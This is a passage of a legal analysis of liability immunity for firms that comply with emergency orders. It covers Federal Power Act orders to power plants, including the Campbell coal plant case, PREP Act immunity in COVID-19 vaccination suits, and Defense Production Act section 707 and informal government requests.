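The department sometimes issues orders that are broader than the statutory protection. An order of July 2, 2026 let Duke Energy run certain units at full output despite air-quality "or other permit limitations" under federal, state or local law "or other applicable source of law". If one of those limits came from a zoning permit, the 2015 amendment might not cover the breach, in which case Duke would have to rely on ordinary preemption.

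### Two orders in detail

The first order after the amendment went to the Grand River Dam Authority, a utility owned by the state of Oklahoma, on April 14, 2017. Hutchins (2017), in *Department of Energy Turns the Reliability Safety Valve*, explains that a federal rule on mercury and other toxic emissions required the utility to fit pollution controls to one of its units or stop running it. The utility had planned to replace that unit with two others, but lightning disabled one and floods in Louisiana delayed construction of the other. The order let the old unit run without the controls, but only as needed to supply reactive power, which keeps the voltage on the lines steady. Before the 2015 amendment, the utility would have risked a citizen suit for every hour the unit ran past the rule's deadline.

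The order that the department issued to California's grid operator on September 6, 2020 had much tighter limits. Los Angeles County had just recorded its highest temperature ever, 121°F, and wildfires had knocked out lines carrying 1,600 megawatts. The governor had already suspended state permit rules for the afternoon and evening, but he could not suspend federal ones. As *Calif. Order Shows Power Act's Enviro Liability Shield At Work* (Eames, 2020) describes, the department's order allowed named gas-fired units at three sites to exceed air-quality limits between 2 p.m. and 10 p.m., through September 13, on days when demand exceeded the expected supply. The grid operator first had to exhaust every other practical source, including customers willing to use less. A Long Beach unit that exceeded its limit on the operator's instruction was protected at 9 p.m. but would not have been at 11 p.m.,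 when the order did not apply.

Eames traces these limits to the Yorktown orders. The Sierra Club had objected that the first of them did not confine the plant to the hours the emergency required, and the department's later versions told the companies to use all other reasonable resources first. The conditions therefore decide in practice how much the firm may do with impunity. (Eames's firm represented Mirant over the Potomac River plant, and Hutchins wrote for the same firm's blog.)

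### The orders of 2025 and 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events since 2000 for which the Department of Energy used section 202(c), and 23 of them began in 2025 or 2026. One event can produce many orders. The department's *2025 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2025) lists 14 orders through mid-November of that year. The Congressional Research Service identifies four more from December, and a gap in the numbering and a renewal it mentions together imply a nineteenth. The department's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists 68 through November 13, counting each extension separately.

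| Purpose of the order | 2025 | 2026, to November 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a plant open past its planned closure | 10 | 21 |
| Winter Storm Fern (January) | 0 | 20 |
| Other short spells of extreme weather or tight supply | 1 | 16 |
| Puerto Rico's power system | 6 | 8 |
| Other | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 68 |

The orders for storms and heat waves resemble the California order. A grid operator or utility usually asked for them, and they lasted days. The shortest one the Congressional Research Service found was for Texas in September 2023 and applied for four hours on each of two days.

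Grid operators do not appear to have asked for any of the orders that postpone plant closures. The first orders, in May 2025, covered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan and part of the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania, which burns gas and oil. By November 2026 the orders covered seven facilities, six of them coal-fired, according to WUSF's *Health experts say keeping an Orlando coal plant open is driving up* (2026). The Department of Energy has kept renewing them for about 90 days at a time, and the latest for Campbell runs to February 12, 2027. The D.C. Circuit set aside an earlier Campbell order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026).

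Permission to pollute may matter less for these plants than for a plant that runs above its permit in a heat wave, because a coal unit with valid permits and working controls may break no environmental rule by staying open. Its owner faces new problems with workers who have accepted other jobs, suppliers whose contracts have ended and buyers of the site. The 2015 amendment does not address any of these problems.

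The renewed emergency order for Unit 4 at the H.A. Wagner plant in Maryland illustrates this protection. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026) reports that an agreement with the state limits the unit to 438 hours a year when it burns oil, and that by August the regional grid operator, PJM, estimated that the unit had no hours left for 2026. PJM had tried to change the limit, but state and federal regulators told it this would take a long time. The order of November 17 lets the unit exceed the limit during certain declared emergencies and a few other defined cases. PJM must report each excess to the department on the next business day, and the unit must still pay any fees and buy any allowances that its emissions require. The statute frees a firm from "any requirement" under the environmental law it breaks, so the owner might have argued that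 it owed neither, but the order leaves little room for that argument.

### Attacks on the grid

The same 2015 act created section 215A to address a "grid security emergency," meaning the occurrence or imminent danger of a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack, with significant harm to the reliability of critical parts of the grid. Once the President identifies such an emergency in writing, the Secretary of Energy may order any "emergency measures" the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore reliability. An order lasts at most 15 days, and the President must make a new written determination for each renewal.

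Section 215A excuses firms from complying with a wider set of rules. Action necessary to comply with an order does not violate any rule, order, regulation or provision of the Federal Power Act, including the mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid and FERC's market rules. When owners, operators and users of critical grid facilities take such action, it also counts as compliance with a section 202(c) order, so they get the environmental protection too. The Act does not protect gross negligence, which is an extreme departure from ordinary care.

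Suppose malware is spreading through a utility's control system, and the Secretary orders the utility to disconnect a substation. The disconnection breaks a reliability standard and cuts short a power sale that FERC's rules required the utility to complete. Section 215A excuses both violations. Section 202(c) has no such provision, so a utility that broke a reliability standard under a 202(c) order would have to argue that the order overrode the standard. If the disconnection also ruins a batch of medicine at a nearby factory, the factory's negligence claim arises under state law, and neither section bars it. In its 2018 Federal Register rule, the department described section 215A's protections as covering the Act's own rules, the reliability standards and environmental law. It did not mention contracts or injuries.

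### Could the department cut power to a data center?

Section 202(c) is a poor fit for stopping a dangerous computing job by cutting the building's electricity. It lets the department require connections, generation, delivery, interchange and transmission, all of which put power onto the grid or move it around. It does not mention disconnecting a customer or ordering one to use less.

There is an argument the other way. The Congressional Research Service describes the power as reaching "almost any change to the operation" of the electricity system. During a shortage, an order to deliver scarce power to hospitals may leave none for a nearby data center, and the statute lets the department choose what delivery will best meet the emergency. But this argument is untested. The Congressional Research Service found no order on the department's website requiring even a power plant to reduce its output,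 though grid operators routinely require this. Meanwhile, Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that six grid operators have filed proposals that cover, among other things, when they may curtail data centers and other large customers.

The purpose of the order is a bigger obstacle than the verbs. The emergencies listed in section 202(c) all concern electricity. A model that helps its user design a weapon does not create a shortage of power, and a court would be unlikely to treat it as one of the "other causes".

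Section 215A is better suited to a shutdown, because the "emergency measures" it covers are not limited to ways of supplying power. Its orders may also go to any "user" of critical electric infrastructure. A large data center connected directly to the high-voltage grid is arguably a user. The case is harder for a smaller one on a local line, because critical electric infrastructure must be part of the bulk-power system, which excludes facilities used in local distribution. The President must also find that there is an attack on the grid or a solar storm. An order to switch off a data center's machines might qualify if software running on them were attacking the grid's control systems, but it would not if the software were attacking banks instead.

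Even a valid order would leave the data center's owner open to lawsuits. If the owner were the compute provider from the earlier example, cutting the power would stop the hospital's software along with the customer's job. The AI developer's claim for breach of contract and an injured patient's claim for negligence would not involve emissions or the Federal Power Act's rules. The utility that cut the power would be little better protected if the provider sued it for failing to supply electricity. If the utility's duty to supply came from a FERC rule or order, it could argue under section 215A that no breach occurred, but that argument would not cover a duty that came from an ordinary supply contract or a state-regulated rate schedule.

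### Backup generators in Winter Storm Fern

The department has already issued orders that affect data centers, with the opposite aim. On January 22, 2026, before Winter Storm Fern, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he would order the use of customers' backup generators if plants connected to the grid could not supply enough power. He excluded generators at critical facilities. According to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), an order two days later authorized the Texas grid operator to direct backup generators at data centers and other large customers to run. The operator could do this only as a last resort, during the alert level at which operators cut customers off or just before declaring it. PJM and Duke received similar orders on January 26, and utilities in Florida received related ones at the end of the month. The department's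 list includes 12 more orders from May to mid-October with the same kind of authorization.

A data center running on its own generators keeps computing and leaves grid power for others, so these orders offer little precedent for halting a computing job. They do show that section 202(c) can affect a data center's operations through its grid operator. Energy Central's *DOE expands use of emergency orders amid winter freeze* describes PJM's authorization as including data centers that volunteered to leave the grid. If a volunteer's generators exceed the hours or emissions allowed by its air permits, the statute's reference to voluntary compliance should protect it from a fine. A plaintiff could argue that the order went to PJM, not the data center. The statute protects "a party" without defining the term, but its opening paragraph refers to "parties affected by such order", which is broad enough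 to include a customer that the operator directs.

The Congressional Research Service could not determine how much anyone had used the generators. If a generator had failed and the servers had gone down, the data center's customers could have sued under their contracts, and the 2015 amendment would not have given the owner a defense.

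## How does the PREP Act decide who is immune and for what?

The PREP Act can protect a pharmacist if a customer sues her over a COVID-19 vaccination, because it covers activities that the government recommends, even if no one ordered them. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act would not help her, since a pharmacist who gives these vaccinations is normally not obeying a federal order.

The Act has no effect until the Secretary of Health and Human Services publishes a declaration in the Federal Register. The declaration sets the scope of the immunity in advance, and the Secretary can amend it later. A court applying the PREP Act decides whether the defendant, the product and the loss fall within the statute and the declaration, whereas a court applying section 707 or section 202(c) examines what the firm did to comply with an order.

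### The declaration

Before issuing a PREP Act declaration, the Secretary must determine that a disease or other health threat is a public health emergency or that there is a credible risk of one, so a declaration can come before any emergency. *PREP Act Questions and Answers*, published by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), distinguishes this declaration from the better-known declaration of a public health emergency under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. A section 319 declaration lets the department waive certain Medicare rules, among other things. PREP Act immunity does not depend on a section 319 declaration unless the Secretary says so.

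For each product, the declaration must identify the disease, the time period, the population and the geographical area. The Secretary can start protection at different times for different activities, for example by covering manufacturing immediately but mass dispensing only after an emergency begins. The limits on population and area apply to the people who run or staff a program, but not to manufacturers and distributors. If a declaration covered an antiviral only for adults in Texas, a clinic that knowingly gave it to a child in Oklahoma could lose its immunity, but the manufacturer would still be immune.

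Before issuing a declaration, the Secretary must consider whether it is desirable to encourage people to develop, make and use the product. Encouragement matters more here than under the Defense Production Act, because a firm generally has to fill a rated order under that Act, but a vaccine maker that fears lawsuits can decide not to make the vaccine.

### Covered persons and covered countermeasures

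According to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (2022), the "covered persons" whom the Act protects include the United States, manufacturers and distributors. They also include "program planners", such as a state government that supervises a vaccination program, and "qualified persons", such as the nurses and pharmacists who give the injections. Their employees and agents are covered too. According to ASPR, a private employer or community group can be a program planner even if it only provides the building.

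The product must be a "covered countermeasure". One type is a drug, biological product or device for fighting a pandemic or epidemic, if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, licensed or authorized it. Another is a product against a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as a material threat. The Act also covers products that the FDA has authorized for emergency use. In March 2020 Congress added certain respirators, including N95 masks, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services extended the COVID-19 declaration to them the next month. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can choose only among products that fit these definitions.

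The declaration then lists the activities it recommends. The COVID-19 declaration covers manufacture, testing, development, distribution, administration and use, but only if the activity relates to a federal contract or other federal agreement, or is part of a public health response authorized by a federal, state, tribal or local authority. In October 2020 the health department's General Counsel took the view that uses recommended in public health guidance count as authorized. On that view, an employer that followed federal guidance to set up a testing site in its parking lot could be immune even if no official had contacted it.

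### Loss and its cause

The PREP Act makes a covered person immune "from suit and liability" under federal and state law for claims for loss. Because the text includes "suit," a PREP Act defendant in federal court has a better argument than the contractor in *GEO Group v. Menocal* for appealing immediately if the judge refuses to dismiss the case.

The PREP Act defines "loss" as any type of loss, including death; physical, mental or emotional injury; fear of such an injury; and property damage, including business interruption. It therefore explicitly covers injury claims, while courts still disagree about whether section 707 bars them. It is less clear whether the PREP Act bars fines, because a regulator that fines a pharmacy has not suffered a loss.

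The loss must have a causal relationship with the administration of a covered countermeasure to an individual, or with an individual's use of one. This includes a causal relationship with earlier stages, such as the product's design, labeling or sale. In *Cowen v. Walgreen Co.* (2022), a woman went to a pharmacy for a flu vaccination and received a COVID-19 vaccine by mistake. She argued that any vaccination could have caused her injuries, so they had no particular connection with a covered product. A federal court in Oklahoma dismissed the case because, by her own account, the COVID-19 vaccine had caused her injuries.

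The COVID-19 declaration broadens the causal link by defining "administration" to include managing the places where people receive countermeasures, with "security and queuing" as examples. The immunity could therefore apply to a claim by a patient hurt in a badly controlled line at a vaccination clinic, even if she never got the vaccine.

### Preemption

While a declaration is in effect, a state may not enforce any legal requirement for a covered countermeasure that differs from or conflicts with a requirement under the Act. This clause is separate from the immunity, which bars claims for loss. In August 2020, the Secretary authorized state-licensed pharmacists to give recommended vaccines to children aged 3 to 18, despite any state law to the contrary. If a state board disciplined a pharmacist for vaccinating a five-year-old, the immunity would not apply because the board would not be claiming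 a loss, but the pharmacist could argue that federal law had displaced the state's age limit. The clause would not help her against a federal regulator.

### How the COVID-19 declaration grew

The Secretary issued the declaration in March 2020, effective February 4. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* (2025) describes its amendments, which numbered 12 by the end of 2024. Some only clarified the wording, but others extended the declaration far beyond COVID-19 products. The authorization for pharmacists covered routine childhood vaccines, such as measles shots. These counted as countermeasures to a threat that COVID-19 may have caused, on the reasoning that the pandemic had reduced vaccination and would therefore lead to more infectious disease.

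In 2021 the department let more people give COVID-19 vaccines. By March those allowed included dentists, veterinarians, supervised students, and doctors and nurses whose licenses had lapsed within the previous five years. Most had to meet conditions such as completing federal training.

Many of these protections would have ended with the section 319 emergency on May 11, 2023. Two days earlier, the department extended some of them through December 31, 2024. The twelfth amendment, issued on December 11, 2024, extended them again through December 31, 2029. That date applies to products connected with federal agreements, products that the FDA has authorized for emergency use against COVID-19, licensed COVID-19 vaccines, and approved diagnostic tests. It also applies to pharmacists who give COVID-19 or seasonal flu vaccines. Manufacturers get 12 more months to arrange disposal of their products.

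Other protections have already ended. Pharmacists generally lost their immunity for routine childhood vaccines in May 2023. The Secretary can amend the dates again, so a firm has to check the version in force on the day it acts. A state court made the main legal change of 2025 in a case about a vaccinated teenager.

### Nursing homes and unused countermeasures

The Act clearly covers a claim by a patient who reacts badly to a vaccine, but it is much less clear whether it covers a claim by a patient who fell ill because nobody gave her a mask. Thousands of deaths in nursing homes made the question important, but the best-known decision did not resolve it.

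In the Third Circuit's *Estate of Joseph Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings, LLC* (2021), the families of four people who died of COVID-19 sued two New Jersey nursing homes for negligence in state court. They alleged that the homes had failed to provide protective equipment, diagnose the disease in time or monitor food preparation, and had let staff and visitors in without masks or temperature checks. The homes tried to move the cases to federal court.

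The homes first argued that they had been acting under federal officers, which can entitle a private defendant to have its case heard in federal court. The judges said that obeying regulations, however detailed, is not the same as helping the government do its own work, and that the documents the homes called federal directives were mostly guidance. The homes also pointed out that a federal agency had listed them as critical infrastructure, but the same list included clergy, plumbers and dry cleaners.

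The homes' second argument was "complete preemption", a rare doctrine under which a federal statute displaces a group of state claims so thoroughly that courts treat them as federal claims from the start. The court held that the PREP Act does this only for the one kind of lawsuit it creates, for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and the families had alleged negligence. Finally, the homes argued that the cases depended on an important federal issue. But immunity was only a defense the homes might raise, and the families could state their claims without mentioning it. The cases went back to state court.

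The court in *Maglioli* expressly left the state judge to decide whether ordinary preemption barred the claims, so it did not hold that the Act fails to protect nursing homes. After the decision, the homes had to argue for immunity in state courts, which might disagree with one another. A later Third Circuit panel treated *Maglioli* as foreclosing the same three arguments.

The text favors the families on the unanswered question. The PREP Act requires a link to the administration or use of a countermeasure, whereas section 707 expressly covers a "failure to act". In December 2020 the Secretary amended the declaration to say that immunity may cover a failure to administer a product, for example when it is scarce. A reasonable argument supports that example. If a home has one dose and two patients, giving the dose to the first means withholding it from the second, so the second patient's loss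 relates to the first patient's treatment. The argument doesn't extend to a home that had plenty of masks but didn't hand them out, or to food preparation.

A commentary from the Petrie-Flom Center (2021), a health law center at Harvard, warned that the homes' broader theory would extend the Act's immunity well beyond injuries from vaccines or defective equipment, to claims over failures to use countermeasures. Almost any poor infection control involves a product that somebody could have used. If that were enough for immunity, the Act would protect a home that did nothing as fully as one that followed the government's recommendations, even though Congress wrote it to encourage people to use these products.

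A similar problem affects contract claims. If a vaccine maker sends its doses to the government and leaves a hospital chain without any, the chain suffers a business loss connected with the product's distribution. But that loss comes from doses its patients never received, though the maker could argue that it comes from doses other patients did receive. If the government had issued a rated order for the doses, section 707 would be the safer protection, because it most clearly covers claims by displaced customers.

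### Children vaccinated without consent

In these cases, someone had clearly used a countermeasure. In November 2021, Vermont and a school district held a vaccination clinic at an elementary school in Brattleboro. According to the complaint, the father of a six-year-old boy had told the assistant principal a few days earlier that he and his wife did not consent. On the day of the clinic, a worker took the boy from class and labeled his shirt with another child's name and birth date. The boy protested, "Dad said no." Clinic staff distracted him with a stuffed animal, then gave him a dose of the Pfizer vaccine.

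His parents sued the state, the district and several individuals for battery, gross negligence and fraud, among other things, and later added a claim under the state constitution. The Vermont Supreme Court ruled against them in *Politella v. Windham Southeast School District* (2024). It wrote that to survive dismissal, they had to allege facts showing at least one of four things: that a defendant was not a covered person, that some of the conduct had no causal link to administering a countermeasure, that the injection was not a covered countermeasure, or that no declaration was in effect.

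The parents could show none of these. The state and the district were program planners, and the individuals were their employees or agents. Taking the boy out of class was part of managing the clinic, and the court treated even the assistant principal's complaint about low registration as related to running it. The parents argued that the staff had no training on consent and that Vermont's own state of emergency had ended, but the court said neither point mattered under the Act.

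After the ruling, Vermont still required parental consent to vaccinate children at school. The Act removed the parents' claim for damages when someone ignored that requirement. ABC News' *Vermont ruling does not say schools can vaccinate children without parental consent* rebutted online claims that the ruling let schools vaccinate children against their parents' wishes.

Courts elsewhere had reached similar results. In 2012, a New York appeals court dismissed a mother's suit over a county nurse who mistakenly vaccinated her kindergartener during the H1N1 flu outbreak. The federal government had filed a brief supporting the county. In 2023, a Kansas court dismissed a suit against Walmart, whose pharmacist had wrongly told a 15-year-old that she didn't need her mother's consent. Maine's highest court reached a similar result on March 4, 2025, in another case about a school clinic, according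 to the Network for Public Health Law's *Hogan v. Lincoln Medical Partners* (2025).

Seventeen days later, the North Carolina Supreme Court departed in part from this pattern in *Happel v. Guilford County Board of Education* (2025). After several members of a high school football team caught COVID-19 in August 2021, the school told players to get tested or obtain medical clearance before returning to practice. Tanner Smith, who was 14, went to a clinic at the school for a test. A private medical society ran the clinic in partnership with the school and also offered vaccinations there. Smith and his mother alleged that workers called her for consent to vaccinate him and that, when she didn't answer, one worker told another to "give it to [Smith] anyway", although he objected and his stepfather was waiting in the parking lot.

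The court agreed that the Act barred the battery claim. But it allowed claims under the state constitution, which it read as protecting a parent's right to make medical decisions for her child and a person's right to refuse treatment the law does not require. It reasoned that the Act's immunity covers only tort injuries, and that a violation of a constitutional right is not one.

The statute gives this reading some support, since its examples of loss are all harms for which tort law commonly awards damages. But the lower court's reading, which led it to dismiss the whole case, is probably better. The Act covers "all claims for loss" under state law, which includes a state constitution, and both of the family's claims arose from the same injection. In a similar objection, Justice Riggs's dissent accused the majority of rewriting an unambiguous statute, the Carolina Journal reported in *Split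 NC Supreme Court permits teen’s forced COVID vaccination suit*.

Justice Berger, writing separately, asked whether the immunity should apply only if the countermeasure was lawfully administered. That condition would leave very little of the immunity, because a person who has acted lawfully in every respect seldom needs it. It would make the PREP Act something like the *Yearsley* defense.

*Happel* poses little legal risk to a drugstore acting on its own, because the constitutional claim it allowed requires a "state actor". McConnell (2025), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, described the decision as an exception for claims against government actors. A private firm that works with a public agency faces more risk, because the medical society was also a defendant and the court assumed without deciding that the family had valid constitutional claims. The case then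 returned to the trial court, and in May 2026 the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Happel v. Guilford County Board of Education* still listed it as ongoing.

### Certainty and breadth

An advance declaration helps a firm most when the firm does what the Secretary anticipated. A carmaker ordered to build ventilators in 2020 could not tell from section 707 whether an injured patient could sue. But the FDA authorized certain ventilators for emergency use, and the COVID-19 declaration covered devices for treating the disease. The maker of an authorized ventilator could therefore rely on the PREP Act against the patient, and could confirm this before building anything. Likewise, the defendants in *Politella* won without a trial because the complaint contained the facts the Act required.

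Immunity is less certain in borderline cases. A pharmacist's protection may depend on the product, its route of distribution, the patient's age and the date. The General Counsel's opinions on such questions do not bind courts, although the December 2020 amendment stated that the declaration must be construed in accordance with them. The Third Circuit gave no weight to the department's views on which courts could hear the nursing-home cases.

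The drawback of this certainty is that the Act protects unnecessary conduct. Immunity requires a link to a product, not to a government order, so a worker who labels a child with the wrong name can be as well protected as one who makes no mistake. Congress made an exception for willful misconduct and created a compensation program, but both require a death or serious physical injury. The Politellas alleged no physical harm, so neither was available to them.

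The Secretary's control of the scope further broadens the immunity, because the Act bars courts from reviewing the Secretary's determinations. A decision such as treating measles vaccines as part of the response to COVID-19 is therefore hard to challenge. A later Secretary could also narrow the declaration, and a firm that had planned around the 2029 date would then have to reconsider its plans. It would have less reason to worry about its past conduct, since the preemption clause continues to apply to conduct that complied with the declaration, even after the declaration ends.

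## Does the protection hold if the order was informal or is later struck down?

A firm usually has to obey an emergency order long before a court can decide whether the order was lawful. If the court strikes the order down, the firm can be liable under ordinary law for having obeyed it. A contractor, for example, loses its *Yearsley* defense. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act and section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act are exceptions.

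### Orders that a court later rejects

Section 707 protects compliance with an order even if the order "shall thereafter be declared by judicial or other competent authority to be invalid". Under the matching provision of the Federal Power Act, section 202(c)(5), if a court stays, modifies or sets aside an emergency order, whatever a party did to comply "while the order was in effect" keeps its protection from environmental law. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* reads the provision the same way.

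The second clause preserves much less than the first, because section 202(c) never barred contract or tort claims to begin with.

The clauses also differ on timing. Suppose the Navy sends the valve shop a rated order in March, and on June 1 a court holds the order invalid. The refinery cannot recover for the valves it missed in April. If the shop is still turning the refinery away in July, whether the refinery can recover for that refusal depends on the word "thereafter" in the clause. It could mean after the order was issued, which would protect the shop in July as well, or after the firm complied, which would not. The second meaning fits the clause's purpose better, because the clause protects a firm from having to predict what a court will do, and by July the shop already knows the court's ruling.

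Even on that reading, some July losses would be covered. If the shop used its last alloy on Navy valves in May and new alloy takes two months to arrive, the July shortage results "directly or indirectly" from what the shop did while the order was in effect. Section 202(c)(5) leaves less room for dispute because protection depends only on whether the order was in effect when the firm acted.

A plaintiff could also argue that an order beyond the agency's powers was not issued "pursuant to" the Act, as Section 707 requires. This fails as a general argument because exceeding a statute is one of the most common reasons courts strike down orders, so the clause protecting firms that obeyed orders later held invalid would rarely apply. The argument is stronger if a firm rearranged its production because of a letter from an official who plainly had no power to issue orders. A court might then decide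 that the letter was not an order at all.

### The Campbell plant

The litigation over the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan shows why firms need such a clause. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had planned for years to close the plant, and the state's utility regulator and the regional grid operator had approved the closure. On May 23, 2025, eight days before the closing date, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. According to *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, the company had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices.

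Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations asked the D.C. Circuit to review the order. Under the Federal Power Act, such a petition does not suspend an order unless the court specifically says so, so Consumers had to comply in the meantime. The court ruled on September 11, 2026, more than 15 months after the department issued the order and about a year after it expired.

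The three judges agreed that the department had exceeded its authority. They read section 202(c) as the last of three steps. Section 202(a) encourages utilities to coordinate voluntarily, and section 202(b) lets FERC order a connection or a sale of power if a state or utility requests it. Only section 202(c) lets the department act without a request. The court also relied on the states' long-standing control over which power plants open and close. It concluded that an emergency means a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply that calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states.

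The department's evidence fell well short of that. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department had cited two documents, a reliability assessment that found adequate resources for the region's expected peak demand and a set of auction results that showed sufficient capacity. The court objected that the department had not said how severe a shortfall might be, or when, where and how likely. At oral argument, the government's lawyer claimed that the Secretary has "sole discretion" to decide how much risk is too much, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act*, an essay by a lawyer who had filed a brief supporting the challengers. The court set the order aside without sending it back for a better explanation, because the department lacked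 the power to issue it.

The ruling changes little under environmental law for a utility that had already complied. Suppose Campbell had exceeded a pollution limit on July 15, 2025, because the first order required it to run. That order was in effect that day, so section 202(c)(5) would still bar a fine or a citizen suit, even though the order has since been held unlawful.

Consumers would not need to show that it had believed the order was valid. If it did, a plaintiff could dispute that belief. The department's regulations define an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy", and when it adopted them in 1981 it said that section 202(c) did not allow orders to replace prudent utility planning. A careful lawyer reading this in May 2025 might well have doubted that the department could stop a closure the regulators had approved.

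It is harder to say whether the protection covers what Consumers has done since the ruling. By September 2026 the department was on its sixth Campbell order, but the court had vacated only the first, and petitions against four of the extensions were still pending. Common Dreams' *Federal Appellate Court Kills Trump Bid to Keep 'Old, Expensive, and Dirty'* reported that a Consumers spokesperson said the company was continuing to comply with the current order. The department issued a seventh order on November 13, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026).

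It is less clear that the seventh order defied the court than CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* suggests, because a timely rehearing petition ordinarily delays an appeals court's mandate, the formal step that puts its judgment into effect. On October 26 the department asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing mainly that the panel wrongly required it to defer to the states (Climate Litigation Database, *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*). West Virginia and 12 other states filed a brief in support. The petition was still undecided on November 18, when Michigan and the environmental groups argued that the department had misread the ruling (Mehta, 2026, *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing*).

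If Campbell exceeds a pollution limit under the seventh order, Consumers has a stronger case than a plaintiff would. The plaintiff can argue that following an order doesn't count as compliance when a court has already rejected its legal basis. But the seventh order is a separate one, and no court had stayed it or set it aside by the time of those November filings. A utility that disobeys also risks civil penalties, and section 202(c)(5) makes no exception for a firm that expects a court to strike down an order.

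Other utilities have taken the same view. CenterPoint Energy owns the Culley coal plant in Indiana, which is under a similar order. In February 2026, one of its executives urged the administration not to renew that order, calling the plant inefficient and increasingly unreliable. After the Campbell ruling, the company still said that the decision "does not change" the department's direction and that it would keep complying, according to Indiana Public Media's *Michigan wins coal plant case, but Indiana’s plants still remain open* (2026). Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'* reports that several lawsuits over the other plants had been waiting for the Campbell decision, so courts may strike down more of these orders after utilities have obeyed them for a year or longer. The clause keeps regulators from punishing those utilities, but it does not reimburse them. Consumers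 joined the case mainly to defend its right to recover its costs from ratepayers, which is a separate dispute before FERC.

### Requests in place of orders

Both clauses are written for cases where the government has issued an order. Officials often prefer to make a request first, and a firm that complies may have nothing in writing to show a court.

The leading case is *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas*, which the Fifth Circuit decided in 1976. Eastern had ordered around 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft, which later merged into McDonnell Douglas. As the Vietnam War expanded, military work took priority for engines, parts and labor, and Douglas delivered about 90 of the planes late. Eastern sued, and a jury awarded it roughly $24.5 million.

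The Fifth Circuit rejected the trial judge's view that military priorities could excuse a delay only if the government had imposed them through formal orders or regulations. The government had deliberately run much of its wartime program by informal request, a practice known as jawboning, and had kept the compulsory powers of the Defense Production Act in reserve. The court saw no good reason to make a manufacturer refuse a request until an official formally ordered it to comply. It threw out the award and ordered a new trial, at which Douglas could try to prove that military demands had caused the delays.

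The reasoning is attractive because it matches how people behave. If an official calls the valve shop to ask for 80 valves and mentions that she can send a rated order in the morning, the shop's owner has little choice. A rule that protected him only if he insisted on the paperwork would penalize cooperation, which Congress wanted section 707 to encourage.

However, section 707 refers to compliance with a "rule, regulation, or order", and a request is none of these. Douglas also had a defense that many firms lack, because its contract with Eastern excused delays caused by acts of government, including priorities. Much of the opinion concerns that clause and the UCC's excuse for sellers, so the decision gives weaker support to a firm that can rely only on section 707. The decision also does not bind courts outside the Fifth Circuit.

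Rated orders have also become routine, so a court might reasonably ask why an official who wanted the Act to apply did not send one. The shop's owner would be wise to ask for a rated order before he breaks his commitment to the refinery.

### The meatpacking plants

In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 spread rapidly through American meat plants, and several closed. On April 28 President Trump signed an executive order that instructed the Secretary of Agriculture, though many newspapers described it as an order to keep the plants open. It gave the Secretary the President's section 101 powers over the food supply and told him to take appropriate action to keep meat and poultry processors operating, consistent with federal health guidance. The Secretary then wrote to companies urging them to reopen closed plants and warned that he was considering further action under the Act. He did not then issue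 a rated order to Tyson Foods, the largest of the companies.

Workers and their families sued Tyson in state courts, alleging that it failed to protect employees and misled them about the danger. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court under the same federal-officer statute that the New Jersey nursing homes relied on in *Maglioli*.

Two appeals courts rejected Tyson Foods' argument that it had acted under federal officers during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (Eighth Circuit, 2021) concerned four workers who died after an outbreak at a pork plant in Waterloo, Iowa. The court held that a company does not act under a federal officer merely because the government calls its industry critical and talks to it often. The President's executive order could not help Tyson either, because the four workers had caught the virus before he signed it. In *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022),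 a case brought by employees at Texas plants, the Fifth Circuit found that the government had strongly encouraged Tyson to stay open but had never ordered it to.

Both rulings concerned only removal, the transfer of a case from state to federal court. Neither court decided whether section 707 barred the workers' claims, and Tyson could still raise that defense in state court. Removal requires that the firm was helping a federal officer carry out the government's own work, while section 707 requires only that the loss resulted from compliance with an order. The valve shop, for example, complies with a rated order but does not help a federal officer do the government's work.

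Tyson would still have trouble under section 707, because it is hard to say what the company complied with if nobody told it that it must stay open. Its best precedent would be *Eastern Air Lines*, from the same court that decided *Glenn*, because the Secretary's letters also paired a request with a hint of compulsion. But in that case officials wanted Douglas to do particular military work ahead of particular civilian planes, whereas Tyson could cite only a general wish that plants should operate. The workers' main complaint was also about how Tyson ran its plants. The executive order tied continued operation to the health guidance, so a plant that ignored the guidance could not easily attribute the resulting infections to compliance.

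### Executive Order 14387

The 2020 order had no provision on immunity, unlike Executive Order 14387, *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on February 18, 2026. The newer order concerns elemental phosphorus, which goes into munitions and semiconductors, and glyphosate-based weedkillers, which manufacturers make from phosphorus. Under section 3, the order "confers all immunity provided for in section 707 of the Act".

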